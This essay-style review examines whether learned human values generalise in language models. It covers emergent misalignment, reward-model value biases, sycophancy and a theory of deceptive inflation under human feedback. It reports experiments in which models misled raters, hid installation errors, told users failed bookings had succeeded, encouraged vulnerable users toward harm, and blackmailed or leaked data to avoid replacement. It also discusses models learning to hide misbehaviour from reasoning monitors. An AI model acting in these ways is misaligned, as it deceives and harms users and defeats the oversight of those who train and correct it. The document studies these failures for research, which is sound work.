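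In *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), Beren Millidge argues that judging outcomes is easier than bringing them about, so good judgement should carry over to new situations better than skill does. As support, Millidge notes that the layer that turns a language model into a reward model is usually small, that checking a proof is easier than finding one, and that young children know what they want long before they can get it. Millidge concludes that models learn values almost as a by-product of pretraining.

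These reasons are weaker than they look. A small layer that predicts raters' choices is evidence that the choices are easy to predict, but they would also be easy to predict if raters simply liked reassurance. An answer about an eviction doesn't contain everything needed to check it, as a proof does, because the court's decision is missing. Unlike children, who know their own wants, a reward model has to predict someone else's. Millidge also suggests assuming that anything of uncertain value is bad, which is sensible as long as the model can detect its own uncertainty. Millidge makes an exception for strong optimisation, accepting that a policy trained directly against a much weaker reward model could find the reward model's errors.

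### Seeing the same similarities as people

Earlier experiments gave the hopeful argument some support. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) gave simulated agents a set of 50 actions that people had scored for morality. At each of 1,000 steps, an agent chose one of ten actions from the set and received a noisy version of that action's human score. Each agent used a language model's fixed judgements of which actions were alike, and had to learn only the scores. Agents whose similarity judgements were closer to people's learned faster, chose fewer immoral actions while learning, and judged unfamiliar actions better. The result held for ten aspects of human values, including honesty and fairness.

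The paper's theory explains why. In a simple case, an agent knows the scores $y_1$ and $y_2$ of two actions whose similarity to each other is $k$, and meets a new action whose similarity to both is $c$. Its predicted score for the new action is

$$\frac{c\,(y_1 + y_2)}{1 + k}$$

Suppose someone has scored stealing sweets and keeping a lost purse at −1 each, and $k$ is 0.5. If the agent rates shoplifting as 0.6 similar to both, it predicts a score of −0.8 for shoplifting and avoids it. If the similarity is only 0.1, it predicts −0.13 and may try it.

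Wynn and colleagues call human-like representations helpful but not sufficient. Their agents received people's moral judgements directly, so the experiment tested whether such representations reduce extrapolation error but couldn't test whether they prevent a link failure.

### Knowing what people value without being guided by it

Millidge was answering a common claim in AI safety, that capabilities generalise better than alignment. *A central AI alignment problem*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this one of the field's most central technical challenges. The claim could be true even if models understand human values well. A con artist, for example, understands what a victim cares about but uses that knowledge to take their money.

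The difference may come from how mistakes are corrected. If an assistant has learned the wrong notice period for evictions, a court will eventually reject a form, and an assistant that is trying to win cases has a reason to find the error. If it has learned to care more about tenants' approval than their interests, no court ruling will correct that. The assistant may reflect on its goals, but it will do so using the goals it already has. Almost any task rewards an accurate picture of the world, but only feedback designed for the purpose rewards caring about tenants. If that feedback favours agreeable answers, an assistant that is honest with tenants will score slightly worse than one that flatters them, even on the training questions.

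Simplicity can make this worse. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, argue that two networks can perform equally well in training but work differently inside, and so behave differently elsewhere. They draw on a theory of idealised statistical learning in which, for large $n$, a learner favours the solution with the lowest value of

$$n\,\ell + \lambda \log n$$

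where $n$ is the number of examples, $\ell$ is the solution's average loss and $\lambda$ measures its complexity. Suppose a rule that tracks approval has a loss 0.01 higher than a rule that tracks the tenant's interests, but a complexity 10 units lower. With 1,000 examples, the worse fit costs the approval rule 10 and its simplicity saves it 69, so the learner prefers it. With 10,000 examples the figures are 100 and 92, and the better rule wins.

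More data helped here because the labels recorded the tenant's interests, but it did harm in the earlier example, where they recorded what reassured the raters. Pretraining could help in either case by making the right rule the simpler one, but it doesn't change what the labels record.

Both sides expect capable models to describe human values well, so a model passing an ethics exam is little evidence for either view. They disagree about how models will behave. Optimists expect a modest amount of feedback in one area to improve a model's behaviour in areas that received no feedback, and they expect this effect to grow as models learn more from text. Sceptics expect models to remain skilful in new situations but to go wrong wherever what people approve of differs from what is in their interests. Results from the Deep Value Benchmark fit the sceptics' prediction better, because the models tested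 recognised values when the prompt named them but followed surface features when it didn't.

### Love and freedom

Pretraining also doesn't give every model the same values. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. Each model scored every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Gemma gave relatively higher scores to words about relationships, and those built on Llama to words about individual achievement and freedom. When one developer trained a Gemma version and a Llama version on the same comparisons, the highest-scoring answer was "Love" for the Gemma version and "Freedom" for the Llama version.

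The underlying language models had the same leanings before preference training. When Christian and colleagues trained their own Gemma and Llama reward models on identical data, the gap between them narrowed, but removing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons. Qwen, a third model family, still differed from both after that many. Another team's Gemma and Llama reward models remained far apart after more than 630,000 comparisons, perhaps because that team's method was designed to preserve what the language models had already learned. Staying close to a pretrained model may therefore preserve its leanings along with its useful features.

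One-word answers are a narrow test, and neither answer is wrong. But a typical preference dataset contains little information about how to weigh love against freedom, and the choice of base model affected the result where the feedback didn't cover the question.

### Training on one value and testing on the others

The most direct evidence about how values spread comes from Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*. They took 66 values from the constitution Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. These are standards for an assistant's conduct, such as giving honest feedback on creative work, avoiding padding and preferring reversible actions, so the study doesn't cover everything users care about in their own lives.

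The researchers used four base models from the Olmo and Qwen families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Existing preference data covered 49 of the values well enough for training. For each of these values, they used direct preference optimisation to train a separate copy of each model on 4,000 comparisons in which the preferred answer fitted the value better. They also trained another copy of each model for each value by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The examples were responses to synthetic prompts, and the responses displayed the value. This gave 392 models to compare.

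They then tested the models on all 66 values, using 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommended different actions. Another language model judged how well each choice fitted the value in question. If $a$ is a model's average score on a value before training and $a'$ is its score afterwards, the effect of the training is

$$\frac{a' - a}{1 - a} \;\text{ if the score rises,} \qquad \frac{a' - a}{a} \;\text{ if it falls}$$

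For example, if training on honest feedback raises a model's score for avoiding padding from 0.6 to 0.8, the effect is 0.5, because the training closed half of the gap between 0.6 and 1. If the score falls to 0.3, the effect is −0.5.

Liu and colleagues tried to predict these effects before any training. The similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely predicted them, with a correlation of 0.05. Comparing example answers that upheld or violated each value worked much better. The best methods used the model's internal activity, and the most accurate of them reached a correlation of 0.45. One of these methods calculates a persona vector, which is the average difference in internal activity between answers that uphold a value and answers that oppose it.

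Any such measure could reach a correlation of at most about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions, whereas training on honesty can affect tact more than the reverse. A correlation of 0.45 accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the rankings, compared with about four-fifths at the maximum. The descriptions may also have predicted poorly partly because the researchers had removed near-duplicate values, which would have been the easiest cases.

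Different models organised the values in much the same way. The researchers used persona vectors to measure how close the values were to each other, and the results had an average correlation of 0.84 across models and training methods. This is the study's best evidence that broad knowledge of human writing helps learned values generalise. It fits Wentworth's idea that networks trained on human text learn similar concepts, and it suggests that training on one value uses a structure the model already has.

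But the 0.84 measures agreement between models, not whether they organise values as people do. Groups of values based on persona vectors matched the effects of training better than categories based on psychologists' theories of human values. Two models can also agree that love is close to friendship and freedom close to success, yet disagree about which matters most, as the Gemma and Llama models did. The sceptics can also point to the 0.05, since a developer who relied on how alike two values sound would have almost no idea what else would change when training a model on one of them. Liu and colleagues cite work by Ibrahim and others in which training models to be warmer made them more sycophantic and more often wrong.

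The internal measure can help predict how robust a set of values will be. The team trained Qwen-3-8B on 64 different sets of six values, then inserted text into the trained models' conversations that made them appear to have already abandoned those values. Models tended to return to their values more reliably when the persona vectors in the set were similar to each other (a correlation of 0.43). Similarity between the descriptions of the values had no clear relationship with this robustness.

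### When bad conduct spreads

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write code with hidden security flaws. The models then gave malicious advice and praised the Nazis in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, meaning that training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave worse in many unrelated areas.

Owain Evans, whose team made the discovery, discussed the likely cause on the 80,000 Hours Podcast (Qureshi, 2026). A chatbot simulates an assistant with a particular character, and training can change which character it simulates. Human writing contains many people who are malicious in general, but hardly anyone who sabotages code but is otherwise kind and honest. A generally malicious character is therefore the more probable explanation of the new training data.

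In another of the team's experiments, a model learned 90 harmless biographical facts, such as a favourite composer, that together matched Adolf Hitler. It then called itself Hitler and expressed his political views, although none of the facts were about politics. The model could do this only because it already knew about Hitler from pretraining. That knowledge let it generalise far beyond its training examples, but in an unwanted direction.

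The damage is uneven, and ordinary tests can miss it. Qureshi and Evans also discussed a model trained on recipes in which only the seafood dishes contained something poisonous. It suggested freelancing when asked how to make money quickly, but stealing cargo from ships when asked how to do so in the maritime industry. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity on a test question before the narrow training predicted how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. Like the persona vectors, this suggests that what a model learned earlier helps determine where the effects of new training spread. They also tried different training schedules, but found no strong alternative that taught the narrow task equally well and produced better behaviour elsewhere.

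Training on good conduct can also generalise. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) mixed a small amount of training on traits such as honesty and openness to correction into OpenAI's usual reinforcement learning. The model did better on 44 of 53 tests than one trained with the same computing power. When the extra conversations were all about health, the model also improved on tests of deception and of exploiting flaws in its reward. When the conversations excluded health and science, its health answers still improved. These results are close to what Millidge would predict.

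Evans expects such spreading too, but notes that in practice a model can be bad in many ways, almost all of them harmful, whereas developers want one particular kind of good behaviour and want it nearly every time. With a billion users, a chatbot that fails one time in a thousand still affects a great many people.

### Teaching the reasons

If models interpret examples by inferring what would explain them, developers could supply the explanation. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained two copies of a small Llama model on documents about why an assistant might prefer some cheeses to others. The first copy's documents explained the preferences by a commitment to affordability, and the second's by a commitment to American culture. Both copies then learned from the same conversations, in which an assistant preferred, for instance, cream cheese to Brie. These conversations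 fitted both values, and the documents determined which one each copy learned. The first favoured cheaper options in art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

They then applied the method to a test of misconduct in which a model runs a company's email, discovers that it may be replaced, and can prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking company data. Training on documents explaining why an assistant should accept being replaced, followed by conversations demonstrating good behaviour, cut the rate of misconduct from 68% to 5% in one Qwen model and from 54% to 7% in another. Training without the documents, on conversations that included written reasoning, reduced it only to 48% and 14%. With enough of these conversations, however, the second model did about as well without the documents.

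Explanations also made models less likely to reinterpret rules to justify harmful actions. Li and colleagues compared models that had learned five rules alone with models that had also learned the reasons for them. The first Qwen model reinterpreted its rules this way in 20% of cases with the rules alone, 12% when the researchers added more detailed rules, and 2% when they added reasons.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of examples of an assistant resisting temptations much like those in the test reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the example answers also discussed the ethics of the choice, the rate fell to about 3%. The most efficient training data was quite unlike the test. It consisted of conversations in which the assistant advised a user facing a dilemma, and 3 million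 tokens of it worked as well as 85 million tokens of the temptation examples. The model trained on these conversations also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. The reasons given in the answers may not be the only cause of the improvement, because the answers were also better in other ways. When the researchers skipped a final step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit the constitution, misconduct rose to 19%.

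Training on documents about good behaviour doesn't always make models behave better. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, reduced small models' misalignment scores from 45% to 9% by adding documents about well-behaved AI systems to their pretraining. OpenAI (2026), in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, tried to repeat this by training a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 of the same team's documents between pretraining and reasoning training. The documents helped on questions that resembled them. In more realistic conversations, documents about badly behaved AI systems generally helped as much as documents about well-behaved ones, and when the model acted as an agent, neither kind made a clear difference on average. OpenAI suggests that both kinds may simply have made misalignment more prominent to the model.

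The experiments differ in ways that could explain the conflict. OpenAI used mostly fictional scenarios as its documents and left out safety training to isolate their effect. Li and colleagues found that documents alone did far less than documents followed by demonstrations. Perhaps documents mainly affect how a model interprets later demonstrations, and OpenAI's model received none. Anthropic did find that the benefits of documents about Claude's constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that training targeted harmlessness.

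Kutasov and colleagues reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19% with larger sets of these documents and of stories about admirable AI systems. Models that recalled the constitution more accurately also tended to behave better, so they had done more than memorise it. But the models answered differently when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, and this difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released to the public.

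## What happens when people's feedback is shaped by the system that learns from it?

A language model that learns from human writing what people value also learns what they overlook and what flatters them, and training it for approval rewards it for using all of this knowledge. The hospital algorithm inherited a faulty link between cost and illness, but a system trained on ratings can itself make the link between ratings and values worse, because its answers affect what raters see, believe and sometimes want. Collecting more ratings of the same kind doesn't correct this, because the system has influenced those raters in the same way.

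### Errors that raters miss

Suppose a chatbot can answer tenancy questions in two styles. Its plain answers are correct 60% of the time, and raters catch 90% of the errors in them. Its polished answers are correct only 50% of the time, but raters catch just 30% of the errors. If raters approve every answer in which they find no error, the approval rates are

$$\text{plain: } 0.60 + 0.40 \times 0.10 = 0.64$$

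$$\text{polished: } 0.50 + 0.50 \times 0.70 = 0.85$$

A reward model that predicts approval perfectly will score the polished style higher, and more ratings would only reduce the uncertainty in its scores. The two styles would score equally if raters caught 72% of the errors in polished answers.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar effect with real people. The researchers gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's outputs were correct, then compared their verdicts with known answers. Training on human feedback made the model better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people approved wrong answers rose by 24.1% on a question-answering task and by 18.3% on a programming task. The training procedure was standard and was not intended to produce a misleading model.

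Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, provide a theory of such cases. Their rater sees only part of what a system did, forms a belief about the rest, and rates the outcome they expect. With enough ratings, training then pursues

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid o)\, G(s')$$

where $s$ is what happened, $o$ is what the rater saw of it, $B(s' \mid o)$ is the probability the rater gives to $s'$ having happened, and $G$ is the true value.

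In one of their examples, an assistant installs software for a user who sees only a log, and the assistant can discard error messages from that log. Suppose a failed installation is worth −5 to the user if the error is visible and −6 if it is hidden, while no attempt is worth 0. A user who sees no error message, and thinks there is a 20% chance that the assistant hid a failure and an 80% chance that it made no attempt, values the log at −1.2. Hiding a failure therefore scores −1.2 and showing it scores −5, although hiding it is worse for the user.

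Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation: the policy looks better because raters overestimate its results more. In the reverse problem, overjustification, a policy gives up real value to stop raters from underestimating its results. For example, if a successful installation leaves no message and the user is too suspicious of silence, the assistant learns to produce a long log that the user would rather not read. Lang and colleagues prove that if one policy gets the best ratings but isn't the best, and another is the best but doesn't get the best ratings, the first must show at least one of these faults compared with the second. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater.

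Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) also found deceptive inflation in a booking experiment, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained a small Llama model on ratings from simulated users, who asked it to book things such as flights. The booking tool returned an error that the users couldn't see, and they tended to give negative feedback if the model mentioned it. The model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk them out of the trip instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York.

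### Modelling what raters can see

If a developer knows how many errors raters catch, the approval rates are still useful. Rearranging the earlier calculation gives

$$\text{share correct} = 1 - \frac{1 - \text{approval rate}}{\text{catch rate}}$$

For plain answers this is 1 − 0.36/0.9, or 60%, and for polished answers it is 1 − 0.15/0.3, or 50%. The correction works as long as raters catch some errors. If they catch none, they approve everything, and their ratings contain no information about which answers are right.

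Lang and colleagues prove a more general version. If the developer knows exactly what raters believe after each observation and how their choices depend on those beliefs, the ratings determine the true values up to a harmless constant, unless two different sets of values would produce the same ratings. This can happen when different events look the same. For example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant was set to discard errors. If a user thinks the two cases are equally likely and values the log at 5, both cases may be worth 5, or one may be worth −90 and the other 100, since either pair averages to 5. A system that settled on 100 for discarding errors would discard them on purpose, even if it had a perfect model of the user's beliefs.

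Lang and colleagues tested the idea on four versions of two toy installation problems. Standard training missed the best policy in all four, and training that took the rater's beliefs into account found it in three. In the fourth, the agent hid errors because the ratings were ambiguous. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the ratings in that version were ambiguous too.

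A belief model doesn't have to be exact, because when there is no ambiguity, sufficiently small errors in it cause only small errors in the inferred values. How small depends on how informative the ratings are. In the tenancy example, overestimating the catch rate by one percentage point raises the estimated accuracy of plain answers by 0.4 points and that of polished answers by 1.6. If the developer thought that raters caught 40% of the errors in polished answers instead of 30%, the estimated accuracy of those answers would be 62.5%, and the worse style would again appear better.

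Nobody could write down a rater's beliefs about every detail of what a system did. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest modelling beliefs about a smaller number of features that people care about. The raters who rewarded the robot hand when it only appeared to grasp a ball believed that it had grasped it. If a developer knew this, they could treat the raters' approval as evidence that the raters wanted the hand to grasp the ball.

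This method recovers the raters' values if their beliefs vary enough between observations. Suppose raters believe that every booking they see is cheap and on time, and rate each one 5. From these ratings we can infer only that the two features are worth 5 together. If the raters also see a booking they believe to be cheap but late, and rate it 3, cheapness must be worth 3 and punctuality 2. Lang and Forré propose building approximate belief models from the internal representations of large AI models, but their paper has no experiments.

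Approvals alone can't supply the belief model. An approval rate of 85% is equally consistent with perfect raters judging answers that are right 85% of the time and careless raters judging answers that are right half the time. Armstrong and Mindermann identified the same problem with behaviour in place of approval. A developer could estimate how often raters catch errors by giving them answers whose correctness is already known. But the estimate would go out of date as training changed the answers, because the errors that survive are the ones that raters miss. Wen and colleagues' raters approved more wrong answers after training than before.

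### Agreement and flattery

A rater can have all the relevant facts and still prefer the wrong answer because it is more agreeable. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to endorse a user's view even when it is mistaken. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when training increases this tendency. Suppose the starting model endorses a user's false belief in 20% of its answers, and the reward model scores those answers one point higher than answers that correct the user. With the usual KL penalty, weighted by $\beta$, the best policy endorses the belief 40% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 65% of the time at $\beta = 0.5$. If answers that endorse the belief score one point lower instead, the share falls to 8% at $\beta = 1$.

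To find out which case is more common, they took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several replies made sycophancy more common on those questions as the number of replies grew, and less common on the rest.

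Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the problem is worse when the person who asks the question also rates the answer, since that person may share the mistake in it. If they are right, thumbs-up ratings from users are a riskier source of feedback than comparisons by independent raters.

They propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that endorses a false belief. In the example, a penalty of one point brings the rate back to 20%. They prove that the right penalty changes the trained policy as little as possible while preventing any increase in sycophancy, but they didn't test how well it preserves the other benefits of training. The method also requires a way to detect agreement, and a policy could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Finally, it requires a list of prompts that contain false beliefs, which nobody has for questions such as whether to leave a marriage.

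Sycophancy also has sources other than feedback. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models from five families, at stages from pretraining to release. It measured how firmly a model held its answer separately from how far a suggestion moved it. A model that strongly favours its own answer can keep it even when a suggestion moves it further than it moves a model that gives way. For example, a model that favours its answer by 5 units will keep it after being moved by 4, while a model that favours its answer by 1 unit will change it after being moved by only 2.

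Models with only pretraining already gave weight to a claim in the question, and more weight if it came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. But when the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the three pretrained models with usable results abandoned at most 20% of their correct answers at nearly every level of certainty. Released models abandoned more than half of the correct answers they gave with low certainty, and between 6% and 52% of those they gave with the highest certainty.

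This readiness to back down was already present after supervised fine-tuning, before any training on preferences. Preference training reduced it in one model family and increased it in another. The reward model is therefore not the only cause of sycophancy. The study covers multiple-choice questions, and its main experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so larger models that reason before answering may behave differently.

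The GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows how hard it can be to notice the problem when a system is tested with the same kind of feedback it learns from. OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward. It then used the same kind of ratings to judge its user test, along with side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. People who enjoyed being flattered would have raised both the reward and the test score. OpenAI's deployment checks included no test for sycophancy, and its expert testers were more concerned about a change in tone. Each change in the update had also looked beneficial on its own.

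OpenAI afterwards added sycophancy tests to its deployment process and said it would block a launch over sycophancy even when user tests looked good. In its August 2025 account of a joint evaluation with Anthropic, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 had improved substantially on sycophancy. This suggests developers can reduce the problem once they test for it using something other than user approval.

Average ratings can also conceal harm to a few people. In another of Williams and colleagues' experiments, simulated users told a chatbot about urges to do things such as take drugs or steal, and some gave it higher ratings if it encouraged them. The chatbot learned to encourage those users and to give everyone else appropriate advice, even when only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way. It identified the vulnerable users from background information that described them as gullible or dependent on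 the chatbot.

An example with made-up numbers shows why training favours encouraging only vulnerable users. Suppose encouragement raises a vulnerable user's chance of giving a thumbs-up from 50% to 90% but lowers everyone else's from 80% to 20%. If 2% of users are vulnerable, encouraging everybody cuts the overall approval rate by 58 percentage points, while encouraging only the vulnerable users raises it by 0.8 points. In the second case, a company that looked at the average would see a slight improvement. The users in the experiment were simulated, and their cues may have been easier to spot than those of real people, but Williams and colleagues argue plausibly that some real users do reward harmful answers.

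### Learning people's weaknesses

To correct for raters' mistakes, a system needs to know what those mistakes are, and it could use the same knowledge to exploit them. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, illustrate the danger with a simulated video recommender. Each day it picks one of 1,000 videos and earns a reward if the user watches to the end. Videos differ in five features that users care about, such as genre, and five that exploit their irrationalities, such as cliffhangers. The chance that a user finishes a video is

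$$e^{-\Delta_R^2 - \Delta_p^2}$$

where $\Delta_R$ is the distance between the video and the user's preferences, and $\Delta_p$ is the distance between its tricks and the user's weaknesses. The user's benefit is $10 - 100\,\Delta_R^2$, which is negative if they would have been better off doing something else.

Suppose one video has $\Delta_R^2 = 0.05$ and $\Delta_p^2 = 0.7$. The user has a 47% chance of finishing it and gains 5. A second has $\Delta_R^2 = 0.15$ and $\Delta_p^2 = 0.1$, so the user has a 78% chance of finishing it but loses 5. A recommender that maximises completed videos picks the second video, which leaves the user worse off.

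Across 150 simulated users, a recommender that had information about both their preferences and their irrationalities led them to finish about 77% of videos on average, but their average benefit was about −2.4. When a recommender always chose the video closest to their preferences, they finished only about 46%, but their average benefit was about +3. A recommender that started with information about only their preferences did less harm at first, but became more harmful as it learned their weaknesses from what they watched.

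Gorman and Armstrong conclude that it is better for a system to learn values directly than to learn biases and deduce values from behaviour. This advice is hard to follow, because Armstrong's theorem with Mindermann implies that nobody can infer values from behaviour without assumptions about people's biases. Lang and colleagues' correction also depends on knowing where raters go wrong. In the simulation, the harm came from rewarding the recommender for completed videos, and information about users' weaknesses made it better at earning that reward. This gives at least as much support to a different conclusion, that a belief model seems safer if developers use it to interpret ratings and keep it away from a policy that is still training for approval. Even then, the policy may learn the same weaknesses from the ratings, as the recommender did.

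### When preferences change

A system can also raise its ratings by changing what people want. Suppose a tenant facing eviction wants to stay in their flat and has a 30% chance of winning the case. An assistant that scores 1 if the tenant ends up with what they want, and 0 otherwise, averages 0.3 by helping to fight the eviction. If it can persuade the tenant to want to move, and can nearly always find them another flat, it might average 0.95, even though this does nothing to meet the tenant's original wish to stay.

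The assistant may have given the tenant good advice, if the tenant hadn't realised how damp the flat was, or it may have worn them down. The tenant could give the same final rating either way, so a developer would have to know how the change came about and decide which kinds of change are acceptable. Lang and colleagues' correction doesn't help, because it assumes that the rater's values stay fixed.

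The evidence for this is thinner than for missed errors or flattery. The closest experiment is another of Williams and colleagues' simulations, in which users were unsure whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. Users who went ahead had a good experience, which could lead them to rate the chatbot's later replies more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. This shows that a chatbot can learn a strategy that is rewarded only through its effect on a user's later ratings. Williams and colleagues call the set-up unrealistic, and it doesn't show that a chatbot changed any real person's values.

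Earlier theoretical work, which Gorman and Armstrong cite, also gives reason to expect such strategies. Armstrong, Jan Leike and others found that algorithms that learn their objectives while pursuing them can have an incentive to manipulate the learning process. The conversations in Williams and colleagues' simulations lasted at most two turns, and a system that learned from months of contact with the same person would have far more opportunity to influence that person. In its first statement on GPT-4o, OpenAI conceded that it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

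### Penalising the behaviour that shows

Williams and colleagues tried to train such behaviour away, with limited success. Mixing in ordinary safety training reduced the harmful behaviour only a little, although it improved the model's results on safety tests. Using another language model to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, but sometimes led the chatbot to learn subtler manipulation. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

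Penalties can also make bad behaviour harder to detect. Google monitors the reasoning that its Gemini 4 Argon model writes down for signs of misbehaviour. This reasoning is a proxy for the model's conduct, not for human values, but it carries the same risk. A model trained to satisfy the monitors might learn to leave the signs out of its reasoning and misbehave as before. Google says it avoids training directly against the monitors so that it can keep using the reasoning to detect misbehaviour, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*.

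## What would justify relying on a value model outside its training data?

Developers who want to rely on a value model in new situations need evidence not already shaped by its training. The kind of evidence they need depends on how the model might fail.

### Evidence for each kind of failure

If the company with the thumbs-up model wants to use it for questions about eviction, it can check for extrapolation error by collecting users' ratings of eviction answers and comparing them with the model's predictions. The answers should come from the policy the company plans to release, since optimisation changes which answers are common. Leike and colleagues reproduce a check of this kind, in which researchers compared rewards learned from human preferences with the real scores in nine Atari games. The two agreed well in some games, such as Beamrider, and poorly in others, such as Breakout, so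 good agreement in one game did not reliably predict good agreement in another.

A model that passes can predict thumbs-up ratings on eviction answers. To learn whether a thumbs-up indicates good advice, the company needs evidence from outside those ratings. It could ask housing lawyers to review the answers, ask tenants to rate them again after hearing the opposing arguments, or ask tenants after the hearing whether they regret following the advice. These measures are proxies too. A tenant may regret good advice because the judge was harsh, or never regret bad advice because nobody told them they could have stayed. But these measures fail for different reasons than thumbs-up ratings do, so they can reveal a link failure that more ratings would not.

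Even if users, lawyers and former clients all approve of the advice, they may approve because it saves tenants money or because it keeps them in their homes. These reasons can favour different advice when a landlord offers a tenant cash to leave. If the evidence doesn't settle which matters more, the company has to make a normative assumption, and it should state the assumption so that other people can dispute it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) states its assumptions openly. They are that a single number represents how much a person values each option, that the person's errors follow a normal distribution with a known spread, and that both the person and the machine know all this. Anyone who accepts Chang's account of hard choices can object to the first assumption, which would be harder if it appeared only in training code.

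Passing one of these tests doesn't show that a model would pass the others. A model can predict ratings perfectly even when the raters are misinformed, and it can match lawyers' judgments in every familiar case but get an unfamiliar one wrong. A sensible normative assumption doesn't help if the model gets the situation wrong. Leike and colleagues point out that if a system learns its specification from people, even a mathematical proof that it meets the specification is only as useful as the specification is accurate.

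### Estimating uncertainty

An ordinary reward model scores an unfamiliar answer without indicating that the score is a guess. Developers can instead train several reward models, called an ensemble, and treat disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. They can then lower the effective reward when the score is uncertain, which *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes as pessimism.

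Suppose five models score an answer that promises victory in court 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1. Its average is 0.6, so it ranks above an ordinary answer that all five score 0.5. Subtracting the standard deviation, about 0.37, lowers its score to 0.23 and ranks it below the ordinary answer, which stays at 0.5 because the models agree on it. But if all five models had scored the promise 0.8, the standard deviation would have been zero and the promise would still have ranked first.

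In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, varying only the random seeds used in pretraining and fine-tuning. On data like their training data, the models had nearly identical accuracies. But on two of the three tasks, when two models with different pretraining seeds scored the same 16 responses, they gave their highest scores to different responses more than half the time. Ensembles of five were more robust than single models, especially when each member had a different pretraining seed, but they did not remove errors that all the members shared. Assistants trained for helpfulness still overused formulaic answer formats, and summarisers trained for factual accuracy still wrote summaries that were too short.

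Adding more models helps less than one might expect. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, start from a standard formula for the variance of the average error of $J$ judges:

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one judge's errors and $\rho$ is the average correlation between judges. With a correlation of 0.5, five judges reduce the variance to 60% of a single judge's, and a hundred judges reduce it only to 50.5%. No number of such judges is worth more than two independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine language models acting as judges, which made them worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the test. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one.

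Afrin and Shihab also prove that judges' scores alone can't reveal an error that all the judges share. If every judge gives the promise 0.8, its true score may be 0.8, or it may be 0.3 with every judge 0.5 too high. An ensemble can therefore catch some extrapolation errors, but it can't catch a link failure if all its members learned from the same misleading ratings. Optimisation can also exploit shared errors. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained against several evaluators at first improved at school mathematics, but late in training its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

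Developers can estimate uncertainty in other ways, and none is clearly best. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared four common methods and found that the size of the reward model and the model it started from mattered more than the method. Improvements shrank as models got larger, which the paper attributes to larger models' overconfidence. The paper did not test how well the methods hold up during reinforcement learning.

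*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) trains a reward model to predict a range of scores, then uses held-out data to adjust the ranges until they contain the correct value at the intended rate. This kind of guarantee normally holds only if new cases resemble the held-out ones, but an optimised policy tends to produce cases that don't. If the held-out data consist of ratings, the ranges also can't reveal a link failure.

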